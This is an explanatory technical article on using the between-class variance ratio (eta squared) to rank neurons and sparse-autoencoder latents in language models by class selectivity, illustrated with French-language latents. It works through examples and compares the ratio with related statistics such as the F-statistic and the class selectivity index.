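# Ranking neural network features by class selectivity with the between-class variance ratio

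## Units, features and labels in a neural network

The between-class variance ratio, which statisticians call eta squared, is a score for the internal parts of a neural network. Given a set of inputs that people have sorted into classes, such as texts sorted by language, it measures how much of the variation in a part's output is associated with the class, on a scale from zero to one. Researchers who study the insides of networks use scores like this to rank thousands or millions of candidate parts by how closely they follow the class.

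A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the list before it. In a language model, a network that predicts text, the standard unit is a neuron. It multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation on that input. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a neuron has a separate activation at every token position (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Image networks often have another kind of unit, the convolutional feature map, which applies one small filter at every position in the image and produces a grid of activations. Comparing either kind of unit with a label requires reducing these activations to one value per input.

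The word "feature" is looser. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used it for a property of the input that most people would recognise, and noted that the field had no agreed definition. Barez and colleagues reserve it for structures inside the network that both predict a concept and causally affect its expression. A ranking needs a less demanding definition, in which a feature is any single number that a researcher can read off the network and score, whether or not it affects what the network does. This includes units and the position of a layer's activations along a chosen direction.

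### Why one unit responds to several things

One way to find which part of a language model responds to French text is to look at its individual neurons. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in Pythia, a family of open language models, that was active on tokens in French text and on little else. In other languages, it was also active on French names and words strongly linked to France. They thought the neuron was probably dedicated to French, but stressed that this is hard to prove because a rare second trigger could go unnoticed among billions of tokens.

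Many neurons in the early layers responded to unrelated phrases. One in the smallest Pythia model responded to "prime factors", "International Coven" and a large collection of other unrelated phrases. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic, and a unit that responds to a single thing monosemantic. Barez and colleagues call a unit polysemantic only if changing its activation also influences the model's behaviour for each of the unrelated concepts.

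The usual explanation is that networks seem to represent more properties than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a small example. A layer with two units has space for only two directions at right angles, but it can represent three properties if their directions are 120 degrees apart. For example, the properties might be that a text is in French, that it mentions a dog, and that it is a recipe. A reading along the French direction then gives the full French signal minus half of each of the other two signals. If a text mentions a dog but is neither in French nor a recipe, the French reading is −0.5, and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero removes the error. If all three properties are present in equal strength, the directions cancel and the layer's activations are the same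 as for a text with none of them. The arrangement works well as long as French recipes that mention dogs are rare, but each of the two units now responds to at least two of the properties.

Units can also mix properties without crowding. Shi and colleagues point out that if two properties lie along directions at right angles to each other, but at 45 degrees to the axes of the units, each unit responds to both properties even though the directions do not interfere. Both properties can still be recovered without loss by reading along their own directions. Mixing can also come from words with more than one meaning. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) asked whether a neuron that is active for both a lender and a riverside has compressed two concepts or just responds to the word "bank". They compared pairs with the same word and different meanings against pairs with different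 words and the same meaning. In models from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the shared word consistently produced more overlap than the shared meaning. A search for French has the same problem, because strings such as "chat" and "pain" are also English words.

### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

If the directions of interest do not line up with the units, researchers can look for those directions by training a sparse autoencoder, a small second network, on the first network's activations. At each token, the autoencoder computes a much longer list of numbers from the layer's activation vector x. Each entry in the list is a latent. In the simplest version, a latent's activation is max(0, w·x + b), where the weights w and the offset b are specific to that latent. The autoencoder then approximates x by multiplying each latent's activation by a fixed direction, also specific to that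 latent, and adding the results together with a constant.

Training reduces the error of this reconstruction while limiting the number of active latents, either by penalizing their activations or by keeping only the largest few. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) give the intuition that a body of text may span a vast number of concepts, but any one sentence contains very few. Each latent may therefore come to represent one concept. The goal is to find a latent that is active on French text and inactive elsewhere.

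The first well-known success was *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), which extracted interpretable latents from a language model with a single layer. About eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Its three autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and in each, fewer than 300 were active on a token on average. In the largest, 65 per cent of the latents were dead, meaning that they stayed at zero over a sample of ten million tokens, which left close to 12 million that were not.

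Latents do not come with labels, and even a small autoencoder can have too many to read through. The one in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has 6,144 latents, with only eight active at a time, and its makers built a tool to guide users to those worth examining. In the June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Kevin Der and colleagues complain that a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of latent activations, and that many latents are "boring" because they concern syntax or particular tokens.

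A latent may mix several meanings, and a concept may have more than one latent. Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18 to 36 per cent of autoencoder latents blend different senses of a word. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) describe concepts that split across several latents. French seems to be a mild case of such splitting. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) ranked latents by how much more active they were in one language than in nine others. For most languages the top latent scored much higher than the rest, but for some the second latent also scored high. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the second latent for French was also one of the top two for Spanish.

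### From texts to columns of numbers

To score a latent, a researcher needs labeled inputs. A label is a categorical property of the inputs, such as the language of a text, and a class is one of its values, such as French. A label with many classes can also be split into yes-or-no labels, as Gurnee and colleagues did for language (French or not, German or not, and so on). Here are four short texts with made-up activations for a French latent, where each word and each full stop is one token.

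| Text | Class | Activation on each token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le chat dort. | French | 2, 3, 3, 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Il pleut à Lyon. | French | 3, 4, 4, 4, 0 | 3 | 4 |
| The cat is asleep. | not French | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| We met François in Lyon. | not French | 0, 0, 4, 0, 2, 0 | 1 | 4 |

The mean of a column is the sum of its entries divided by the number of entries. For the four averaged activations above, it is 1.5. The variance is the average squared distance of the entries from their mean, so it is zero if every text gets the same activation and grows as the activations spread apart. For the same four numbers, the squared distances are 0.25, 2.25, 2.25 and 0.25, so the variance is 1.25.

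Reducing the activations in a row to one number is called pooling. *Pooling Attention* (2025) recounts that text researchers took the practice from computer vision, where it works the same way. A feature map with a 7 by 7 grid of positions has 49 activations for a picture, and pooling replaces them with their mean or maximum. In the table, the mean puts the English sentence about François below both French ones, while the maximum puts it level with the higher of the two. For a property such as language, which belongs to nearly every token of a text, the mean seems the natural option. For something that may occur only once in a long document, such as a mention of a dog, the maximum keeps a signal that the mean would dilute.

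The way researchers combine a latent's activations across tokens depends on their purpose. Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, averaged over the tokens of each sentence to find latents specific to a language. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, took the maximum because they wanted a general description of documents. Their autoencoder takes activations from Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B and has 65,536 latents, so a thousand documents would become a table with a thousand rows and 65,536 columns. Adding a column with each document's class provides the data needed to score every latent.

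Der's group at Anthropic pooled earlier, averaging the language model's own activations over one speaker's turn in a conversation and training the autoencoder on the averages. Averaging apparently keeps the general meaning of a turn but loses specific details. A language model judge preferred the resulting latents 77 per cent of the time as a complete description of a turn. However, the judge picked the right turn out of ten 74 per cent of the time with these latents and 95 per cent with ordinary ones, which often contain specific phrases from the text.

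Gurnee and colleagues warned that a pooled value cannot distinguish a feature for French from a feature for French nouns, since both give higher values on French sentences. They examined individual tokens to settle the question for their French neuron. Deng and colleagues found that a French latent is less active on a French noun when the preceding words are Spanish than when the noun stands alone, so the latent's activation does not depend on vocabulary alone.

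The other texts in the dataset matter just as much. If all the non-French texts are English, a latent that responds to both French and Spanish looks as specific to French as one that responds only to French. Deng et al. and Wong et al. both drew their sentences from collections that contain the same content in many languages, so that differences in subject matter are not mistaken for differences in language.

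### Selectivity and the uses of a ranking

Informally, a feature is selective for a class if its activation on members of the class differs from its activation on other inputs reliably enough that someone could make a good guess at the class from the activation alone. A feature can be active on French text without being selective for French. Wong and colleagues collected the latents of Llama 3.1 8B that were active in each of a hundred sentences in a given language, then fed the model sequences of random tokens. Nearly all the same latents were active on the random tokens too, and many of them appear to respond to punctuation, whitespace and other things common to all languages. Once these latents were excluded, fewer than five per language typically remained. For the non-English languages in that analysis, the strongest remaining latent was highly active on its own language and close to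 zero on the others.

Rankings are most commonly used to decide which features to inspect. A researcher might take the twenty latents with the highest scores for French and read the texts on which each is most active, or have a language model write a description of each. Jiang and colleagues had a language model write descriptions from ten phrases that activate a latent and ten that do not. A mistake in the ranking wastes only some reading time in this case. Reading only the strongest examples can also hide what else activates a feature. Gurnee and colleagues noted that the top twenty texts for the "prime factors" neuron would have hidden most of its other triggers.

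A ranking can also be used to choose inputs for a small classifier that predicts the class of a new text from a handful of features. Because the ranking scores each feature separately, the top-ranked features may not be the best combination. In Pythia, Gurnee and colleagues found three polysemantic neurons that all responded to the phrase "social security" and to many unrelated things. Each neuron could be even more active on something else, but the sum of their activations separated the phrase from nearly everything else. A ranking might also put two near-copies of a French latent at the top, even though the second would add almost nothing to the first.

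Studies disagree about whether latents are the right inputs for a classifier. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reports that latents summed over tokens, then reduced to active or inactive, beat both word counts and classifiers on the model's ordinary activations. Peng and colleagues describe a larger test, with 113 yes-or-no tasks on text, in which classifiers on latents did no better than classifiers on the original activations. The choice of baseline explains at least some of the disagreement, since Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the apparent advantage of pooled latents shrinks when the competing classifier can also pool over tokens. Peng and colleagues conclude that autoencoders are more useful for discovering concepts that nobody specified in advance than for detecting known ones. If they are right, a ranking against the label "French" helps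 more with understanding the latents than with building a language detector, for which simpler methods exist.

Finally, a ranking can supply candidates for intervention, in which a researcher switches a latent off or turns it up and observes the output. The useful intervention on a French latent depends on the task. Lamsiyah and colleagues contrast a system that removes language information from stored texts, so that a search can match meanings across languages, with work that strengthens that information so that a model answers in a chosen language. In either case, a high rank makes the latent only a candidate, because a feature can predict the language of a text very well without the model using it.

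## The variance decomposition and the meaning of zero and one

Suppose a dataset contains eight texts, four in French and four in other languages. A latent's pooled activations are 4, 5, 6 and 5 on the French texts and 1, 2, 1 and 0 on the others. Most of the variation seems to be between the French texts and the others. The between-class variance ratio measures this share by splitting the variance into a part between the classes and a part within them.

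The mean activation is 5 for the French texts, 1 for the others and 3 overall. The last three columns of the table give squared distances.

| Class | Activation | Activation to overall mean | Class mean to overall mean | Activation to class mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| French | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| French | 6 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| French | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| not French | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
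| not French | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| not French | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| not French | 0 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Sum | | 36 | 32 | 4 |

The total sum of squares is 36, of which 32 is between classes and 4 is within classes. The ratio is 32/36, or 0.89, so the label accounts for 89 per cent of the variance in this latent's activation.

### Why the two parts add up

In a single row of the table, the two parts need not sum to the total. For the French text with activation 4, the total squared distance is 1 and the parts are 4 and 1, so the parts exceed the total by 4. For the French text with activation 6, the total is 9 and the parts are again 4 and 1, so they fall short by 4. These differences always sum to zero within each class.

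To see why, write x for an activation, c for the mean of its class and m for the overall mean. The distance from x to m is the distance from c to m plus the distance from x to c:

x − m = (c − m) + (x − c)

Squaring both sides gives

(x − m)² = (c − m)² + (x − c)² + 2(c − m)(x − c)

The last term, the cross term, is the discrepancy in each row. The factor 2(c − m) is the same for every input in a class, so the cross terms in that class add up to 2(c − m) times the sum of x − c. The sum of x − c is zero because c is the class mean, and the distances above a mean balance the distances below it. The cross terms therefore add up to zero in every class, and only the two squared terms remain.

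Dividing the sums by the number of inputs turns them into variances. In the example, the total variance of 4.5 is the sum of a between-class variance of 4 and a within-class variance of 0.5. The between-class variance is the variance of the class means, with each mean weighted by how common its class is. The within-class variance is the average of the variances inside the classes, with the same weights. Statisticians call this result the law of total variance, and for a random activation X and class C they write it as

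Var(X) = Var(E[X | C]) + E[Var(X | C)]

where E[X | C] is the mean of X in each class and Var(X | C) is its variance there. The between-class variance ratio, or η², is the first term on the right divided by Var(X).

In *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, the English statistician Ronald Fisher (1925) called the split a "purely algebraic identity" that holds whatever the nature of the data. The activations do not need to follow a bell curve, and the classes can differ in size and variance. The split does depend on using means and squares. Deviations from a median do not generally sum to zero, so the cross term would remain with medians.

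Neither part can be negative, so the ratio lies between zero and one unless the feature's activation never changes. In that case the ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. This happens with dead latents, so a ranking has to drop them or place them at the bottom by convention.

The ratio also depends on how the researcher pools the activations. For the four short texts in the previous section, the same latent has a ratio of 0.80 with mean activations but 0.21 with maximum activations. The ratio falls because the English sentence about François in Lyon adds much more within-class variance when its strongest token represents the whole text.

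### The form for two classes

For a yes-or-no label, let p be the base rate of the class, V₁ the variance of the activation inside it, V₀ the variance outside it and V the total variance. Subtracting the within-class share from one gives

η² = 1 − [p·V₁ + (1 − p)·V₀] / V

In the example, each class has a variance of 0.5 and the total variance is 4.5, so the ratio is 1 − 0.5/4.5, or 0.89 as before.

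In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) used this form, which they called the reduction in variance, to find out what individual neurons respond to. They studied copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, trained from different random starting points, and looked for neurons that were active on the same inputs in every copy. In one medium-sized copy, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met their threshold. To interpret such neurons, they wrote several hundred automated tests that gave each token a yes-or-no label, such as whether it contained a digit or was all in capitals. Other labels came from software that tags parts of speech and grammatical roles. They then computed the ratio for each neuron with each label. Each row of their dataset was a single token, so no pooling was needed.

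The most common type of neuron they found was active approximately if and only if the current token was a particular word or part of a word. This is the ideal case for the ratio because the label captures nearly everything the neuron responds to.

The between-class variance also has a short form when there are two classes. Let d be the gap between the two class means. The mean of the labeled class lies (1 − p)d from the overall mean, and the mean of the other inputs lies pd from it on the opposite side. Squaring these distances and weighting them by class frequency gives

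p(1 − p)²d² + (1 − p)p²d² = p(1 − p)d²

The ratio is therefore p(1 − p)d²/V. With p = 0.5 and d = 4, the numerator is 4, as in the example. The factor p(1 − p) shrinks as a class becomes rare, which affects rankings enough to need a separate discussion.

### Pearson's ratio and Fisher's analysis

Statisticians used the between-class variance ratio long before neural networks existed. In *On the Partial Correlation Ratio* (1915), Karl Pearson recalled describing its properties in a footnote to a 1903 paper, then more fully in a 1905 memoir. The ordinary correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, so it can miss a strong relationship that curves. Pearson wanted a single number for the strength of a relationship of any shape. He called it the correlation ratio and wrote it as η (eta). It is the square root of the between-class variance ratio, which is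 therefore also called eta squared. In the example with eight texts, η is 0.94.

In his textbook *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics*, Udny Yule derived the ratio the same way as the GPT-2 study, dividing the average variance within groups by the total variance and subtracting the result from one. He then calculated it from the variance of the group means instead, because finding the variance within every group by hand "would be exceedingly laborious". Both methods give the same answer, and on a computer the choice hardly matters.

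According to MacTutor's *Earliest Known Uses of Some of the Words of Mathematics (V)*, Fisher introduced the word "variance" in a 1918 paper on genetics as a name for the square of the standard deviation. The square is convenient because the variance of a sum of two independent quantities is the sum of their variances, while standard deviations do not add in this way. The phrase "analysis of variance" dates from the same year, but the statistical procedure now called that took shape in Fisher's 1921 work on crop yields, and his 1925 book made it widely known.

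The analysis of variance starts from the same split as the correlation ratio. The analysis mainly tests whether class means differ by more than chance would produce, while the ratio describes the share of the variance that the classes account for. In *The Goodness of Fit of Regression Formulae, and the Distribution of Regression Coefficients* (1922), Fisher worked out how the ratio behaves in random data. Harold Hotelling published an equivalent formula in 1925 and credited Fisher a year later.

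Fisher wrote that the ratio's usefulness as a descriptive statistic was "extremely limited". Karl Pearson's son Egon complained in a review of Fisher's book that Fisher had passed over a long-established method in a few words. Fisher's objection was about the number of classes, and it matters more for some uses of the ratio than for others.

A related quantity, the intraclass correlation, is easy to confuse with the ratio. It measures how similar two members of the same class are, such as two brothers from one family. Fisher described it as the fraction of the total variance due to the cause that members of a class have in common. His formulas imply that, for classes with k members each and an intraclass correlation of ρ,

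η² = [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

In the example, k is 4 and η² is 0.89, so ρ is 0.85. The difference between η² and ρ becomes negligible with thousands of inputs in each class. With only four, η² is 0.25 even when ρ is zero, so small samples inflate the ratio.

### The ratio as a measure of prediction

The ratio is also the proportion by which knowing a text's class reduces the average squared error in guessing the latent's activation on a randomly chosen text. If the class is unknown, the guess that minimizes this error is the overall mean, and the error equals the total variance. Once the class is known, the best guess is the class mean, and the error falls to the within-class variance. In the example, it falls from 4.5 to 0.5, a reduction of 89 per cent.

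The between-class variance ratio equals R squared, the share of variance explained, in a least-squares regression of the activation on class indicators. Each class has one indicator, a column that is 1 for members of the class and 0 for all other inputs. The fitted value for each input is the mean activation of its class, because the mean minimizes squared error within the class. R squared is one minus the ratio of the remaining squared error to the total. In this regression, that ratio is the within-class share of the variance, so R squared is the between-class share.

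If the classes have a numerical order, a researcher could fit a straight line instead. Fisher's example used the number of eye facets, on a roughly logarithmic scale, in fruit flies raised at nine temperatures. The total sum of squares was 16,202, of which 12,370 lay between the temperatures, so the ratio was 0.76. A straight line accounted for about 11,974, or 0.74. The gap is small, but Fisher found it much larger than chance would explain. No curve based only on temperature can exceed 0.76, because the class means give the best prediction at each temperature. It follows that, however numbers are assigned to unordered classes such as languages, their squared correlation with the activation cannot exceed η².

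With two classes, a straight line can always pass through both class means, so the line and the means make identical predictions. The ratio therefore equals the square of the point-biserial correlation, which is the correlation between the activation and a label coded as 0 or 1. The covariance of the activation and the label is p(1 − p)d, and the variance of the label is p(1 − p). Dividing the squared covariance by the product of the two variances gives p(1 − p)d²/V.

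Squaring the correlation removes its sign. A latent with activations of 1, 2, 1 and 0 on French texts and 4, 5, 6 and 5 on other texts would also score 0.89, although it is much less active on French. Someone looking for latents that become active on French needs to check which class mean is higher, or rank by the unsquared correlation.

The ratio measures how well the class predicts the activation, but detecting French requires predicting the class from the activation. Yule pointed out that two variables have two correlation ratios, one in each direction. For a label coded as 0 or 1, the reverse ratio is the share of the label's variance explained by the best possible rule for predicting the label from the activation. The two ratios can be very different, which explains several of the odd cases below.

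### Shifts, scales and logarithms

Adding a constant to every activation leaves the ratio unchanged, because it shifts all the means equally and does not change the variances. Multiplying every activation by 10 also leaves the ratio unchanged, because it multiplies both the between-class and the total variance by 100.

The ratio doesn't depend on a latent's scale, which is useful because that scale is partly arbitrary. Doubling a latent's activation and halving the direction it multiplies would leave the autoencoder's reconstruction unchanged. A score that depended on scale would rank the two versions differently, even though they do the same thing.

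Taking logarithms does change the ratio, because it compresses large activations more than small ones. The table shows the scores of two latents before and after replacing each activation x with log(1 + x). One is the latent from the eight-text example. The other, called the spiky latent, has activations of 30, 30, 30 and 300 on the French texts and 0 on all the others.

| Latent | Ratio on raw activations | Ratio after the logarithm |
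|---|---|---|
| Original: 4, 5, 6, 5 and 1, 2, 1, 0 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Spiky: 30, 30, 30, 300 and 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.26 | 0.89 |

Taking the logarithm reverses the order of the two latents. It doesn't change how well either one distinguishes French, since a threshold separates the classes perfectly in all four cases. On the raw scale, the one activation of 300 produces most of the within-class variance. Neither scale is right for every purpose. The raw scale may be more natural if later layers of the network use the activation linearly, but a researcher who only wants to know which texts activate a latent might prefer the logarithm. The choice of scale can determine which latents rank highest.

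### Scores near one

A ratio of exactly one means all inputs in the same class have the same activation and at least two classes differ. Yule described the correlation ratio as measuring how closely the data approach a "single-valued relationship", in which the class determines the activation. When the ratio is just below one, the class means differ and the activations vary little around them compared with the overall spread.

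For two equally common classes with the same variance, the ratio is g²/(g² + 4), where g is the gap between the class means in within-class standard deviations. The last column of the table shows how often a threshold halfway between the means would give the right class, assuming the activations in each class are normally distributed.

| Gap in standard deviations | Ratio | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
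| 1 | 0.20 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 84% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 98% |
| 6 | 0.90 | 99.9% |

In this setting, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a fairly good detector, though it may look mediocre. Raising the score from 0.8 to 0.9 has little effect on the number of mistakes, which is already close to zero.

Without the bell curve, a high score still guarantees reasonable separation when the two classes are equally common. By Cantelli's inequality, a quantity with variance V lies a distance t or more above its mean at most V/(V + t²) of the time, and the same limit applies below the mean. Let t be half the gap between the class means, so that t² equals the between-class variance. Because V/(V + t²) rises more and more slowly as V grows, the average of the limit over the two classes is at most the within-class variance divided by the total variance. A threshold halfway between the means therefore misclassifies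 at most a fraction 1 − η² of the inputs. A latent that scores 0.89 gets at least 89 per cent of them right, but for a score of 0.3 the bound guarantees nothing better than guessing.

A feature can separate two classes perfectly and still have a ratio below 1. For example, suppose the activations are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in one class and from 1 to 2 in the other, with equal numbers in each. A threshold at 1 separates the classes perfectly. The class means are 0.5 and 1.5, so the between-class variance is 0.25. The variance within each class is 1/12, as it is for any even spread over an interval of length 1, so the total is 1/3 and the ratio is 0.75. The remaining quarter of the variance is within the classes. The reverse ratio, which is the share of the variance in the class label explained by the activation, is 1.

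The spiky latent, at 0.26, is a more extreme case of perfect separation with a low score. A feature that separates two classes perfectly can score arbitrarily close to zero, for instance when one class always has activation 0 and the other has activation 1 except for a very rare, very large value.

Variation inside a class can also come from a label that is too coarse. Gurnee and colleagues found GPT-2 neurons that activated most strongly on the token for a single letter of the alphabet and more weakly on tokens that began with that letter. If the label is "this token is the letter", the weaker activations count as variation among the tokens outside the class. A label with three classes (the letter itself, tokens that begin with it and everything else) would account for more of the same neuron's variance.

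### Labels with many classes

Suppose the texts are divided equally among ten languages. One latent has activation 1 on French and 0 on every other language. A second has activation 1 on five languages and 0 on the other five. A third has a different activation for each language, constant across all texts in that language. All three score 1 against the ten-class label, so a score of 1 does not show which language is responsible or whether the latent distinguishes all ten.

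The class means show how much of the between-class variance comes from each class. Each class contributes its frequency times the squared distance of its mean from the overall mean, and these contributions sum to the total. For the latent that is active only on French, the overall mean is 0.1. French contributes 0.1 × 0.9², or 0.081, and the other nine languages together contribute 0.9 × 0.1², or 0.009. French therefore accounts for 90 per cent of the between-class variance.

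Another option is to score a latent on a separate yes-or-no label for each language. The French latent scores 1 for French and about 0.01 for each other language. The other scores are slightly above 0 because, for example, the non-Spanish texts include some French ones. With separate labels, we can also identify a latent that is active on both French and Spanish. Such a latent scores 1 on the ten-class label but only 0.44 on "French or not", because Spanish texts add variance within the "not French" class.

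Splitting a class into smaller ones, without changing the inputs, can never lower the ratio. The variance within the original class divides into variance between the new classes and variance within them, so the between-class variance can rise but not fall. If every input becomes its own class, no within-class variance remains, and every feature that varies scores 1.

The core of Fisher's objection was that the ratio depends on the number of classes. He noted that in the fruit-fly experiment it would depend on the range of temperatures and on how many temperatures the experimenter chose within that range.

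Adding inputs from new classes can lower the ratio, unlike splitting existing classes. Two equally common classes with means of 1 and 5 and a within-class variance of 0.5 give a ratio of 0.89. If we add three classes with means of 2, 3 and 4 and the same within-class variance, so that all five are equally common, the variance of the class means falls from 4 to 2 and the ratio falls to 0.80. The activations in the original classes are unchanged, but the new class means are closer to the middle, which reduces the variance of the means.

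The objection is much weaker for ranking features, because every feature is scored against the same label on the same inputs, so the number of classes is constant. It matters much more when comparing scores across labels. A latent that scores 0.3 on a label with a hundred topics may not be as selective as one that scores 0.3 on a yes-or-no label, particularly in a small dataset. Omega squared and epsilon squared, two adjusted versions of the ratio, correct for the part of this problem that is due to chance.

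### Scores near zero

A ratio of zero means that the class means are equal. If the activation and the class are independent, the ratio over the whole population is zero. The converse is false, because independence requires the entire distribution of activations to be the same in every class.

The simplest counterexample has two equally common classes. Half the activations in the first class are 0 and half are 2, while every activation in the second is 1. Both means are 1, so the ratio is zero. Yet the activation determines the class exactly, so the reverse ratio is 1. The label changes the spread of the activations but not their mean. Replacing each activation x with (x − 1)² makes every value 1 in the first class and 0 in the second, which raises the ratio from zero to one.

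Something similar could happen in an autoencoder. Suppose a latent has activation 10 on a tenth of French texts and 0 on the rest, while on English texts it always has activation 1. Both means are again 1 and the score is zero, even though an activation of 10 guarantees that the text is French. Exact cancellation is presumably rare. Partial cancellation, where a rare strong response in one class offsets a common weak response in another, seems more likely, and it would lower a useful latent's rank without any visible sign of the problem.

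A feature with a clear meaning can also score low because the researcher chose the wrong label. In GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues noticed a neuron that seemed to depend only on the previous token, for example on whether it contained a comma. Labels that describe the current token explain little of such a neuron's variance, except where adjacent tokens are related. Gurnee and colleagues reran their tests with the labels shifted by one position and found many more such neurons, most often in layers 4 to 6. A low score for one label is therefore weak evidence that a feature has no clear meaning.

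### Latents that are active on part of a class

Incomplete coverage is the most important cause of misleadingly low scores in sparse autoencoders. Training limits the number of active latents, so a latent may respond to one kind of French text and stay inactive on the rest. For example, a latent might have activation 1 on a fraction r of the texts in a class with base rate p, and activation 0 on every other text, inside or outside the class.

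The mean activation is r inside the class and 0 outside it, so the gap between the means is r and the between-class variance is p(1 − p)r². Across the whole dataset, the latent is active on a fraction pr of the texts. A quantity that is 1 with frequency pr and 0 otherwise has a variance of pr(1 − pr). Dividing one by the other and cancelling pr gives

η² = (1 − p)r / (1 − pr)

In a set of 1,000 texts, 500 are French, and a latent is active on 50 of those and no others. It covers a tenth of the French texts, and its score is 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. The table shows how the score depends on coverage when half the texts belong to the class.

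| Share of the class on which the latent is active | Ratio |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 75% | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

None of these latents is active on any text outside the class. Their scores fall only because they are inactive on some texts in the class.

A less precise latent can rank higher. Suppose another latent has activation 1 on 60 per cent of French texts and 30 per cent of other texts. A third of the texts that activate it are not French, but its score is 0.0225/0.2475, or 0.091, which is above 0.053. A researcher who wants to label latents by reading the texts that activate them would probably prefer the more precise one.

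The reverse ratio gives the same low score here. When a latent has only two possible activations, predicting the language from it means assigning one guess to each activation, which amounts to fitting a straight line. Both ratios then equal the squared correlation, which is the same in either direction. The low score fairly describes how little the latent helps in guessing the language of an average text. A text is certainly French when the latent is active, but the latent is inactive on 950 of the thousand texts, and the chance that one of those is French is 47 per cent, barely below the 50 per cent one would guess without the latent.

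Real latents also vary in strength when they are active, which lowers the score further. If the standard deviation of the active values equals their mean, the denominator becomes 2 − pr, and the score in the example falls from 0.053 to 0.026. If the active value is constant, its size does not affect the score, because the ratio does not depend on scale.

Coverage depends partly on how the class is defined. In GPT-2, a common word can have four tokens, depending on whether it is capitalized and whether a space comes before it. Gurnee and colleagues found that some neurons responded differently to these variants. If a neuron is active on only one of four equally common variants, it covers a quarter of the class when the label is for the whole word, and it scores about 0.25 if the word is rare. The same neuron scores 1 when the label is for that variant alone.

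Coverage also depends on pooling. Suppose a latent has activation 1 on 1 per cent of the tokens in French texts, independently from token to token, and is never active in other texts. If half of all tokens are French, its score on individual tokens is about 0.005. But it has a 63 per cent chance of being active at least once in a French text of 100 tokens, so taking the maximum over each text raises the score to 0.46.

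Finally, coverage can be low because an autoencoder has split a concept among several latents. Suppose ten latents each have activation 1 on a different tenth of the French texts and 0 on everything else. On a dataset that is half French, each latent scores 0.053. Their sum is 1 on every French text and 0 on every other text, so it scores 1. A ranking that scores latents one at a time would place all ten below a mediocre latent, even though together they identify French perfectly.

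## How the ratio differs from other measures of selectivity

Some other scores would rank those ten latents near the top. The scores disagree mostly because they differ in how they treat the size of the activations and the class members on which a feature stays inactive. For a yes-or-no label, m₁ and V₁ are the mean and variance of the activation inside the class, and m₀ and V₀ are those outside it.

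### Scores that use means and variances

The F-statistic comes from Fisher's analysis of variance. For n inputs in k classes,

F = [between-class sum of squares / (k − 1)] / [within-class sum of squares / (n − k)]

In the example with eight texts, F is (32/1)/(4/6), or 48. Dividing both sums of squares by the total gives

F = [(n − k)/(k − 1)] × [η²/(1 − η²)]

The first factor is the same for all features measured on the same inputs with the same label. The second rises with η², so F and the variance ratio rank features in the same order. But they are not interchangeable as thresholds, because F grows with the size of the dataset. Copying each of the eight texts a thousand times leaves the ratio at 0.89 but raises F from 48 to 63,984.

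Fisher's discriminant ratio compares the gap between two classes with their spread:

J = (m₁ − m₀)² / (V₁ + V₀)

When the classes are equally common, J equals 2η²/(1 − η²), so the two measures again rank latents in the same order. With unequal classes the order can change, because J gives both variances equal weight while η² weights them by class frequency. Suppose a tenth of the texts are French and two latents both have a gap of 1 between the class means. One has a variance of 1 on French texts and 0.1 on the rest, and the other has these variances reversed. J is 0.91 for both, but η² is 0.32 for the first latent and 0.09 for the second. Some textbooks also weight the variances in J by class frequency, which makes the two rankings agree again.

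The difference of class means, m₁ − m₀, ignores spread, so it depends on the scale of each feature. The spiky latent from the previous section, with activations of 30, 30, 30 and 300 on French texts, has a difference of 97.5 and a variance ratio of 0.26. The original latent in the eight-text example has a difference of only 4 but a variance ratio of 0.89. Cohen's d removes the dependence on scale by dividing the difference by a standard deviation pooled over the two classes. Its absolute value ranks features in the same order as η².

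### The class selectivity index

The class selectivity index also starts from class means, but it compares their difference with their sum:

index = (highest class mean − mean over the other classes) / (highest class mean + mean over the other classes)

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted the class selectivity index from neuroscience to test whether selective units matter to a network's output. The index takes a feature's mean activation on the class that activates it most and its mean activation on all other classes, and divides their difference by their sum. For activations that are never negative, it ranges from 0, when the two means are equal, to 1, when the feature is active only on inputs from one class.

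The index can be at its maximum of 1 when the variance ratio is close to 0. For example, suppose two classes are equally common, and a latent has activation 1 on 1 per cent of the first class and 0 on everything else. The class means are 0.01 and 0, so the index is 0.01/0.01, or 1. The variance ratio is 0.005/0.995, or about 0.005, by the formula for partly active latents in the previous section.

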